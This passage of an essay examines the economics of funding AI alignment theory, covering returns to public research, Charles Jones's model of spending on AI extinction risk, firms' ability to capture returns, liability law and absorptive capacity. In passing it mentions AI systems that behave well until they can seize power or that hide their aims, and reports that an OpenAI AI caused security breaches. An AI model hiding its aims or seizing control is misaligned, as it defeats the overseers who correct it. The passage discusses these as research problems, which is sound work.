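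When a change in the non-defence budget raised the government's accumulated research by 1%, business productivity rose by about 0.2% within 8 to 15 years. Part of that rise came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the meantime. Excluding that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1% more accumulated non-defence research raises output by about 0.06%. This research is worth 3.9% of GDP on average, so 1% more of it costs 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about $1.50 of extra output a year for each extra dollar. Their own estimates range from $1.40 to $2.10, or a return of 140% to 210%.

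They found no clear lasting gain from defence research. Secrecy may be one reason, since other people cannot build on classified findings. Another may be that defence budgets mostly pay for developing products, while increases in non-defence budgets pay for more basic research.

The study's main weakness is that it covers one country over about seventy years. Clancy also points out that events such as the launch of Sputnik may have raised budgets by showing that a technology was ready to advance, which would make the money look more productive than it was. But in a 2024 study that Clancy also describes, Arnaud Dyèvre found gains using more than 7,000 observations of individual firms.

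Another method, used by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, compares actual economic growth with growth in an imaginary economy where innovation has stopped. They estimated that a dollar of research yields about $13.30 in benefits. That is an average for all research, public and private, so it is a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve. Innovation Growth Lab reviewed this and other estimates and concluded that social returns are well above private returns, but that there is little consensus on how large the social returns are.

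### Two objections to public funding

Terence Kealey argues that private funding would be enough. He says that industry pays for the science it needs, that companies have to do research even to copy their rivals, and that public money largely displaces private money.

In *Five Free-Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), the think tank ITIF replied to the general free-market case by arguing that federal research attracts industry money, because companies can build on the discoveries. Fieldhouse and Mertens found some support for this, since companies spent more on research after federal research budgets rose. But the increase was fairly small after non-defence budgets rose, and the larger increase that followed rises in defence budgets later reversed. Overall, public money does not seem to have replaced private money, but it has not attracted much either.

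Kealey is right that companies have reasons to do research without a subsidy. Those reasons already applied to the companies Bloom and colleagues studied, and the gap between social and private returns was still large.

The economist Austan Goolsbee raised a different problem. Most research money pays salaries, and training a scientist takes years. If a government increased its research budget by 10% while the number of scientists stayed the same, their pay might rise by 10% with no increase in research. Goolsbee found that federal research spending did raise scientists' pay. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) note in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* that most innovation policies depend on an unstated assumption that more demand for inventors will bring more people into science.

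Over the long run that assumption seems at least partly right. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the numbers of researchers and of new doctorates in science and engineering rose after non-defence budgets did. Their estimate of the return also accounts for any money that went into higher pay, because it measures what the economy gained from all the spending. The objection is more serious for studies that compare research areas, such as the NIH study. If scientists move to a better-funded area, part of the gain there is offset by a loss in the area they left.

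The situation Goolsbee described probably applies to alignment theory now. The philanthropic funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to roughly triple their giving from 2025 to 2026, but the number of people able to do agent foundations research cannot triple in a year. Some of any new money for theory will therefore go to higher pay or to hiring people away from other alignment work.

### How much to spend on AI risk

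Estimates of the return on ordinary research do not show how much to spend on making AI safe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate this directly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers a single future moment at which AI might kill everyone. Until then, people can either consume their income or spend some of it on reducing the risk. The calculation needs these inputs:

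| Input | Main case | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nothing is spent | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

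The value of life is the roughly $10 million that American agencies use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. The main case gives no weight to future generations.

In Jones's main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than 150 times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026.

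These percentages look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, and Jones values a life at about 120 years' consumption by the time the risk arrives, so the benefit is only about 0.4 years' income. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year's.

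In a simpler check, however, spending a whole year's GDP in the main case would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. That is worth about 0.3 years' income, so the spending would not be worth the cost. If the risk were 5%, the same spending would remove 1.25 percentage points, worth about 1.5 years' income, and would be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for very large spending therefore depends heavily on how big the risk is and how much of it the spending would remove.

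Even a corrected version would not show how much of the money should go to theory. Jones treats all spending to reduce the risk as one sum and assumes how effective it would be. That sum could pay for proofs, tests of new models, government inspectors or defences against engineered viruses. The model would give the same total whether all the reduction in risk came from theory or all of it came from inspectors. To divide the money, a funder would need to know how much risk an extra dollar spent on theory removes compared with an extra dollar spent on something else.

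## Can an AI company capture the returns from alignment theory?

Lucking and colleagues estimated that the private return on American corporate research was about a quarter of the social return. That average covers very different kinds of knowledge. A drug company can patent a molecule and sell it for years, while a mathematician who publishes a theorem usually earns nothing when other people use it. How much an AI company could earn from alignment theory depends on what would stop its rivals from using the same result.

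### Ways to keep the returns

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years, but the owner has to publish how it works. Secrecy has no time limit, but it ends when somebody reveals the secret or works it out independently. Lead time is the head start a company gets from being first, when it can sell without competition and learn from experience. Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to make money from an idea, such as factories, sales staff and repair shops.

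The economist David Teece explains why complementary assets often decide who profits from an innovation in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article. He gives the example of the CAT scanner, the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. The British company EMI developed it and began selling it in the United States in 1973, but lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Hospitals needed training and servicing as well as a machine, and competitors such as General Electric were better equipped to provide them.

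Teece calls protection "tight" when a technology is fairly easy to protect and "loose" when it is almost impossible to protect. His example of tight protection is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and his example of loose protection is the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest mix of grains that gives a cow enough protein. Most alignment theory resembles the simplex algorithm, because a competent reader can use the published mathematics straight away.

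Patents offer little help. American law does not allow patents on mathematical formulas themselves, though it allows some on methods that apply them. In 1988, AT&T obtained such a patent for Narendra Karmarkar's faster way of solving the same kind of planning problem, and it sold an $8.9 million computer system to run it. But other mathematicians had already shown that the method was closely related to techniques from the 1960s, and competitors wrote similar programs.

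### What companies rely on

Two large surveys asked American research managers how manufacturers protect their inventions. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports one of them, known as the Yale survey. In it, 650 managers in 130 lines of business rated each method of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

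Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported responses from 1,478 laboratories to a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University survey. Respondents gave the share of their recent inventions that each method had protected effectively. The shares add up to more than 100% because companies often use several methods at once.

| | Yale score, products | Yale score, processes | Carnegie Mellon share, products | Carnegie Mellon share, processes |
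|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (to stop copying) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Learning from experience | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Manufacturing ability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Patents scored poorly in both surveys. Drugs were the main exception, with a score of 6.5 for product patents in the Yale survey, compared with 3.4 for computers. Levin and colleagues suggest that patents work better for drugs because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, while lawyers can argue for years over whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. Managers in the later survey often gave two other reasons for not patenting an invention, which were that rivals could legally invent around the patent and that they would learn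 too much from the application.

Secrecy became much more important for protecting products between the Yale survey and the 1994 survey, though Cohen and colleagues could not say why. They compared large companies in the 33 industries that appeared in both. Secrecy was not among the top two ways of protecting products in any of these industries in the Yale survey, but it was in 24 of them by 1994.

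The surveys cover manufacturers several decades ago, so they are only a rough guide to AI, but the distinction between products and processes is still useful. A new way of training a model is a process, and customers see how the model behaves without seeing how the company trained it. Secrecy suits such methods, particularly if they depend on what Teece calls tacit knowledge, which people can demonstrate but have trouble writing down. For example, an engineer may know from experience which warning signs in a training run to ignore. A theorem is harder to keep secret because most of the work of producing it is writing it down clearly, and one former employee could then pass it on in an afternoon.

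Secrecy would also make some theory less valuable. A company that wants to convince a regulator or a customer that its system is safe may have to show them the argument, and publishing a proof lets outside mathematicians check it for mistakes.

### How human feedback became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known alignment research to have become commercially important. It is a training method, not a theory, but it addresses the theoretical problem that nobody can write a formula for much of what people want. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that doesn't require such a formula.

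Researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score. If one clip scored a point higher than another, the predicted chance that people would prefer it was about 73%. The researchers then trained the robot to earn higher scores. After about 900 comparisons it could do a backflip, although nobody had defined a backflip mathematically.

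OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method.

OpenAI had no exclusive right to any of this. DeepMind's researchers had helped invent the method, and Anthropic had published its own version months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI profited because it was first to offer the public a popular product, which brought it users, data and a famous name. The surveys call these advantages lead time and complementary assets.

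The next development was closer to the case of a public theorem. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed with some algebra that the separate scoring network was unnecessary. Training makes some answers more likely, and the size of that change can serve as the score. A company can therefore train a model directly on people's choices. Meta used this simpler method, called direct preference optimization, in its Llama 3 models. The method made training cheaper for Meta and earned the Stanford researchers a reputation.

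Both results made money because they made models more useful to ordinary customers. For the same reason, some safety researchers worry that human feedback sped up AI development. A theory of how to detect a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power would be harder to sell, because customers would see no difference in their daily work even if the theory were correct and important.

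### Selling interpretability

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, has gone furthest in building a business on interpretability. It raised $7 million in its first year (Deng 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Longterm Wiki lists another $50 million in April 2025, the same amount given in *A genealogy of AI safety*, and names Anthropic as a backer. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a third round of $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company had about 39 employees at the time of that round, in February 2026.

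Goodfire offers a platform for finding out what a model has learned, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. It says it has used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. It also studies scientific models to find out what they have learned about nature. It found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease in a model built by the company Prima Mente. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

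Customers pay for these tools and services, not for theory, but their payments and investors' money support basic research. Goodfire argues that this research is necessary because the field would not exist without it. This can last only while customers or investors are willing to pay more than the research costs.

OpenAI explored buying the startup Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which shows what the expertise might be worth. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had been trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was especially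 interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

Cammarata argues in publicly available work that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought, which challenges the usual reading of superposition. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises some of Goodfire's evidence. When researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

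OpenAI could read and use that research without paying anyone. A buyer who spent $5 billion would presumably be paying for the researchers, their unpublished know-how and their future discoveries. This should help fund interpretability theory, because researchers can use public findings to advertise skills that are not public. It is less encouraging for theorists whose skills no AI company wants. Even Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work with nearer-term uses.

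### Verification and agent foundations

In formal verification, a proof about one customer's program is easier to sell than a general advance in proof methods. Suppose a bank pays for a proof that its payment software never charges anyone twice. Other banks run different software and can't reuse the proof, so the verification company can sell each of them a separate one. But if the company publishes a better general proof technique, its competitors can use it immediately.

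Investors have put substantial money into software that writes proofs. Harmonic, whose system produces proofs that a computer can check, raised $120 million in November 2025. Such tools could be sold for checking code written by AI systems, since programmers can often specify what the code should do. Companies therefore have a reason to improve proof-writing software, but much less reason to work out what a specification for an honest AI system would look like, because anyone could copy the resulting definition.

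No comparable business seems to exist in agent foundations. Logical induction is too general to patent, and it is too slow to run for a head start to be worth anything at present. Keeping it secret would not have protected any sales. A company could have hired Garrabrant and colleagues for their skill, but it would have been paying them to work on some other problem.

Returns from alignment theory might eventually arise as they did from auction theory, an older branch of mathematics about idealised agents. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Google adopted a related design for its search advertisements in 2002, and advertising became the source of most of its income. Vickrey's idea was free to use, and neither he nor his university received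 a share. Google could profit from it because it had a popular search engine.

### Profiting from a public theorem

A frontier AI company has the most capable models, the computers to run experiments on them, and records of how it trained them. These assets might play the same role as Google's search engine. Teece distinguishes generic assets, which have many uses and are easy to obtain, from specialised ones, which a company must tailor to an innovation. Computing power is mostly generic, since anyone with enough money can rent it, while training records are specialised and nobody sells them.

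Outsiders often lack these things. To trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, Goodfire used the training data and software that Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, had released in full. OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of the four. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the assessors do not get the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Outsiders also do not know whether Goodfire's results on neurons hold for the companies' unpublished designs, as testingthewaters notes.

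Even if a theorem about how training shapes a model's goals were public, only a handful of companies might be able to use it. Whether they would profit from it depends on how soon each can apply it compared with the others. Suppose the theorem shows how to prevent costly errors by AI agents, and customers would pay an extra $200 million a year for agents that made fewer errors. If five companies can all apply it within a month, competition will pass most of that gain to customers. But if one company has better records and can apply it a year before the others, it could earn up to $200 million.

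A company with complementary assets might earn money from an alignment theorem it didn't pay for. Those assets give it a reason to want alignment theory to exist, but it would prefer a university or a charity to pay. It has a reason to fund the work only if its funding gets the result sooner, directs researchers to a problem it cares about, or gives it staff who can understand other people's results.

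### When rivals use the science

Companies do seem to respond to who uses their research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, linked 800,000 papers by corporate scientists to the patents that cited them. They took a citation as a sign that the science had helped the patent's owner, whether that was the company itself or a competitor. They found that companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals did.

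The March 2020 draft gives more detail on the study's 3,807 manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. A company's published research was worth more to investors if the company used it and less if close competitors did. Arora and colleagues estimated that about 0.6 of a citation from a company's own patents offset the effect of one citation from a rival's patents, both on the company's market value and on how much it published. They based this estimate on differences in tax credits, as Bloom and colleagues had done, but did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

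Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory is one example. Its ideas helped Apple and Microsoft, which is a common explanation for its eventual decline. But it also gave Xerox the laser printer, which was close to the company's main business and for a time earned back the laboratory's cost.

In 1990, companies' patents cited rivals' science about as often as the companies' own, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues calculated that this shift towards citing rivals might explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate scientific publishing since 1980.

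By this measure, outside use of its research is likely to hurt a frontier AI company more than an ordinary manufacturer. Much of the outside use of a manufacturer's research does it no harm, because the users sell different things. Among companies in the study with any cited research, the typical one received 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting each citation by how closely the two companies competed. The leading AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, so if a result is useful mainly to makers of frontier models, almost everyone outside the company who can use it is a direct competitor.

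This should discourage an AI company from publishing results that would make rivals' products better. It may not discourage the company from publishing results that only prevent disasters, because a company can benefit when its rivals have fewer disasters.

### When the loss is larger than the company

A disaster can cost a company's owners no more than the company is worth, however much it costs everyone else. If the company is worth V and the disaster would cost society L, research that lowers the probability of disaster by d is worth d × V to the owners and d × L to society. The owners therefore undervalue the research by a factor of L/V.

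Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a disaster would destroy it and do $20 trillion of damage in all, so L is 40 times V. The company is considering three research projects, each costing $100 million.

| Reduction in the probability of disaster | Value to the company | Value to society | Who would pay $100 million for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $500 million | $20 billion | Both |
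| 0.01 percentage points | $50 million | $2 billion | Society only |
| 0.0001 percentage points | $0.5 million | $20 million | Neither |

The company pays for the first project even though its owners receive only a fortieth of the benefit, so the cap on its losses does not prevent it from funding theory that is cheap and clearly effective. The cap does lead it to reject projects like the second, whose total benefit far exceeds their cost but whose benefit to the owners is less than the cost. Since nobody can measure d for a piece of alignment theory, a slightly pessimistic guess may be enough to move a project from the first row to the second.

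One objection is that the company's executives care about more than its share price and could die in the disaster themselves. If the company has 5,000 employees and values each of their lives at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, it stands to lose another $50 billion. That raises the value of the second project from $50 million to $55 million, which still looks like a bad investment. The decision would change only if the executives cared a good deal about people outside the company.

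Competition can give the company a stronger reason to pay for research. Suppose there are five such companies, each equally likely to cause the disaster, and that a disaster at any one of them would ruin them all. If the company keeps the second project's result to itself, it removes 0.01 percentage points of risk. If it publishes and all five use the result, they remove about 0.05 points, which is worth $250 million to each of them. The project is now worth paying for, and the company wants its rivals to use the result, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in Arora and colleagues' data. But the other four each gain the same $250 million without spending anything, so every company has a reason to wait for another to fund the project.

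### What liability law would change

The company might lose much less than V if it were not liable for the harm it caused. Suppose its system did $100 billion of damage to strangers but left its own business intact. Without liability, the company might lose only a few customers. If courts made it pay in full, reducing the probability of that accident would be worth as much to the company as to society. Liability can therefore correct the company's incentive to prevent any damage it can afford to pay for.

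If an AI company worth $500 billion caused a $20 trillion disaster, it would go bankrupt after paying $500 billion, and the victims would receive 2.5 cents for each dollar they had lost. Legal scholars call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof". Raising the damages would make no difference, because the owners would already have lost everything.

Compulsory insurance could go further. Suppose the law made the company insure against another $500 billion of damage. If the insurer charged a fair price and recognised that the second project lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would cut the premium by $50 million. That saving, added to the $50 million the project was already worth to the owners, would just equal the project's cost. But the insurer would have to estimate how much a theorem had reduced the probability of an event that has never happened, and few insurers could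 pay a claim of that size.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another approach, in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose such accidents are 100 times as likely as the disaster. If the company had to pay $200 billion for each one, its expected payments would equal the expected cost of the disaster to society, and it could afford to pay them. It would then have good reason to fund research that prevented both the accidents and the disaster. The rule would give it less reason to fund theory about systems that hide their aims until nobody can stop them, because smaller accidents may not precede that kind of failure.

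## Why would an AI company employ alignment theorists anyway?

An AI company can read theorems published by universities and charities for free, but it still needs someone on staff to notice them, understand them and work out what they imply for its own models. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies do research partly to build absorptive capacity, their term for a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced outside it.

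### Research as a way of learning

Nelson and Arrow treated leaks to rivals as a reason for companies to do less research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed that leaks can also be a reason to do more. In *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, Dreyfus restates their formula for the knowledge that a company gains in a given period:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the addition to the company's knowledge.
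- M is the company's own research.
- ΣMⱼ is the total research of the other companies in the industry.
- θ is the share of that research that leaks out, from 0 to 1.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities.
- γ is the company's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use, also from 0 to 1. It rises with M, but by less and less.

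Suppose a hypothetical company has four rivals that do 5 units of research each, and universities contribute nothing. A unit of knowledge is worth $1 million to the company. Its first unit of research costs $0.8 million, the second $1.1 million and the third $1.5 million, because good researchers get harder to find. If no knowledge leaks between companies, the company does one unit.

Now suppose half of all research leaks, which makes 10 of the rivals' 20 units available to the company. The company also loses $0.3 million on each unit of its own research, because rivals learn from it. If anybody could use leaked findings without effort, the traditional result would follow, and the company would use the 10 leaked units and do no research itself, since its first unit would bring in only $0.7 million.

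Cohen and Levinthal change the model by assuming that the company can use only the outside knowledge its own researchers can follow. Suppose one unit of research lets it use 20% of the outside knowledge, two units 30%, and three units 35%.

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company's own finding | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Loss because rivals learn from it | −$0.3 million | −$0.3 million | −$0.3 million |
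| Value of the extra outside findings it can use | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Total gain | $2.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost | $0.8 million | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |

The company now does two units of research, twice as much as when nothing leaked. Its knowledge grows by 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 units, three of which come from its rivals.

The loss in the second row depends on how much a rival's progress hurts the company, so it may be zero for research that only prevents disasters. Without that loss, the third unit in the example would just break even. The motive to learn should therefore be stronger for theory that only makes systems safer, as long as the company has some use for it.

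The example also assumes that rivals don't react. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) models two competing firms that each anticipate the other's learning. If one firm becomes good at learning, the other has a reason to cut its own research, which leaves less to learn from. In this model, the need to learn raises research only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. The market for AI is not small, so theory alone doesn't settle whether the need to learn raises or lowers research there.

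*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) provides some evidence from manufacturing. It compared the research spending of 1,719 business units in the 1970s with the Yale survey's ratings of which sciences mattered to each industry. Cohen and Levinthal expected companies to need more research of their own when outside knowledge, like most university science, was not tailored to their needs. Companies did spend more on research where basic sciences such as physics mattered more, while most applied sciences had a weaker effect. Computer science was an exception, perhaps because it was changing so fast that companies needed more research to keep up. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies did more research where findings leaked more easily, though Cohen and Levinthal did not regard this as a direct test of their model.

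Nelson expected basic research from companies in many lines of business. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company in one line of business may also do a lot of it, if its progress depends on science that other people produce. The company may care less about any particular finding than about being able to respond quickly when a competitor makes a major advance.

This weakens the case that markets underfund research, because others benefit less from a finding they must work to understand. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) proves in a more general model that the social return to research falls relative to the private return as outside findings become harder to absorb. It also corrects Cohen and Levinthal by showing that greater difficulty makes a company's own research more useful for learning only up to a point, since studying a subject doesn't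 help if outside findings remain impossible to use. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that even with absorptive capacity, a gap remains between what companies do and what would be best for society.

### A ticket of admission

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg reached a similar conclusion in 1990. He argued that a company needs its own scientists to interpret and judge existing knowledge, which economists imagine is free to anyone. To keep such scientists, the company must let them do basic research. He called basic research "a ticket of admission to an information network". For example, a published paper rarely describes the approaches that failed, but its author may describe them over lunch to another researcher who has something to offer in return.

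AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises Rosenberg's other explanations. Some companies made basic discoveries by accident while working on something practical. Scientists' aims may also differ from their employer's, and a company that sells to a government may do basic research to show that it is competent.

In *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2021) tested whether access to public science is valuable to companies. They studied about 860,000 patents that the US patent office granted to 4,426 listed American companies between 1980 and 2010. They estimated each patent's value from the movement in the company's share price when the office granted it.

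Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found that patents citing scientific papers were worth only about 3% more than other patents, and the difference was too small to detect reliably among patents from the same company. Yet later inventors cited the science-based patents about 20% more often. They concluded that using public science creates value for society, but that the company using it keeps little of that value because its competitors can read the same papers. The size of the premium is disputed, and *Standing on the shoulders of science* (2024) estimates it at 5.0% to 18.3% among patents from the same company.

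Using science was worth less in fields where many companies held patents, but this reduction was half as large if the company was the first to cite a paper in a patent. Drugs did not fit the pattern. Companies that published research were more often first. Doubling a company's stock of publications was associated with a 13% higher chance that a given patent would be the first to cite some paper. A patent was also about 12% more likely to be the first to cite a paper if that paper came from a conference where the company's own scientists had presented work.

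Anti-cholesterol drugs show both the advantage of employing scientists and its limits. In the 1970s, Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein at the University of Texas explained how the body makes cholesterol, and companies began looking for a molecule that would block the process. Merck was the first to succeed, with lovastatin, partly because its scientists already knew an important chemical in the pathway. After lovastatin succeeded in 1987, Parke-Davis developed a more potent drug, Lipitor, by modelling Merck's molecule. The first company to use a discovery shows the others that it works, so each company has a reason to let a competitor employ the scientists.

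An AI company would gain less from being first than these figures suggest, because part of the advantage came from the broader patents that first users obtained, and patents offer little protection for alignment theory. The company would have to rely on secrecy and its head start.

### Where universities were weak

Companies may also do science because nobody else is doing it. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) covers 466 companies from 1926 to 1940, when American universities still lagged behind Europe's in parts of physics and chemistry. The companies that invested in science tended to depend on those fields.

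At General Electric, for instance, trial and error had failed to stop light bulbs from blackening. Irving Langmuir, a chemist with a German doctorate, found that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament. Others had tried to improve the vacuum, but Langmuir proposed filling the bulb with inert gas to scatter the evaporated particles. The work also led to fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry.

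The companies that did such research were usually large and had few competitors, so they could hope to keep much of the benefit. These associations don't prove that weak universities caused companies to do science. But if weak universities did have that effect, better ones would give companies less reason to do their own research, whereas in Cohen and Levinthal's model more outside science can give them more.

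Both may be true of different kinds of theory. Few universities can train or fully examine the largest AI models, so theory that depends on access to them is in roughly the position of surface chemistry in General Electric's day. The companies that need this theory are also few and large, so they should be willing to develop it themselves when it bears on a problem as pressing as bulb blackening was for General Electric. Agent foundations is also weak in universities, but it would not obviously solve an urgent commercial problem for any AI company.

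### Theorists inside AI companies

AI companies do employ some theorists. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind published a result in agent foundations, proving that any agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Other researchers there studied debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who could not answer it alone. In 2023 they proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can succeed with a modest amount of computation even if its dishonest opponent has vastly more.

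OpenAI brought in the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in 2022 to work on the foundations of AI safety. Aaronson's best-known project there was more practical, a way to hide a statistical signature in a model's text so people could tell where it came from.

Interpretability research provides a good example of a company using outside theory. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied how a brain could represent each scene by activating only a few elements from a large set. If neural networks pack several concepts into the same neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a related method should be able to separate those concepts. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, some of whom had worked on superposition, used such a method to split 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons. Independent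 researchers published similar work at about the same time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied the method to larger models the following year. As with the cholesterol drugs, people who knew the underlying science were among the first to use it, and other companies followed once it seemed to work. The method has been less successful than lovastatin. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave it lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks.

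Anthropic published its work on superposition when it could have kept it private. One reason to publish is that outsiders may extend a company's research in useful directions. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) describes how this work can give the company new ideas and make its jobs more attractive to scientists who want an intellectual challenge.

Direct preference optimization, the training method from Stanford that Meta adopted, needed much less absorptive capacity because the Stanford researchers had already turned their algebra into a procedure that an engineer could try. Logical induction is too slow to run and has not changed how companies train their models. Even a company with a theorist who fully understood it would have had no immediate use for it.

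A company can also have people outside its research teams who understand theory. Paul Christiano helped invent training from human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on the committee that oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. A board member may recognise a result that the company should take seriously, even without doing its research.

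### Too few bets

The nonprofit Resolution was founded chiefly by Geoffrey Irving, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. It argues that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. In its view, the companies mostly react to problems and develop working methods without explaining when they will fail. A theorist might join a company to try a different approach and still be drawn into its more urgent work.

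Irving's career gives the criticism some weight, but Resolution is recruiting researchers and raising money for the alternative, and its announcement includes no count of company projects. Two interpretability teams have moved in the direction the announcement describes. Google DeepMind's turned to more practical work in 2025, and Lindsey reported that Anthropic's has since shifted towards work with nearer-term uses. Still, Google DeepMind's proofs show that the companies have not abandoned theory altogether.

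Absorptive capacity may even encourage the narrowing. A company that does research partly to keep up with its competitors has a reason to study what they study. It also needs only enough theorists to follow the subject, which may be far fewer than are needed to advance it.

OpenAI gave its own view on 19 February 2026, before Resolution's announcement (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026). *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explained why the company was giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, the fund run by the UK institute. OpenAI argued that companies are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds. It wanted outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any company's plans, partly in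 case today's main methods stop working as AI advances.

OpenAI therefore agrees with Resolution that companies will leave some important theory undone, though it presents this as a sensible division of labour. The argument is limited but reasonable. A researcher with access to an unreleased model should probably study it, since others can do the theoretical work that doesn't require access.

But the division of labour works only if people inside the company can understand what the outsiders produce. In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, a grant to outsiders increases T, the supply of outside knowledge, but it doesn't increase γ, the share of that knowledge the company can absorb, unless the company's own researchers spend time on the subject too. UK AISI also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the fund's backers, but each of them will need its own researchers who can understand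 the work.

### Paying for readers

For a philanthropist or a government, publishing more theory may not be enough. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that companies responded little or not at all to advances in abstract knowledge alone. One of their explanations, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), is that companies lack the absorptive capacity to use the ideas.

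The problem is worse when a result has few possible users. Suppose each company that could use a theorem has a 10% chance of employing someone who sees its importance. The chance that at least one company will use it is over 99% with 50 such companies, but 41% with five. This calculation assumes that the companies' blind spots are unrelated, but they hire similar people from the same places, which makes the chance lower still.

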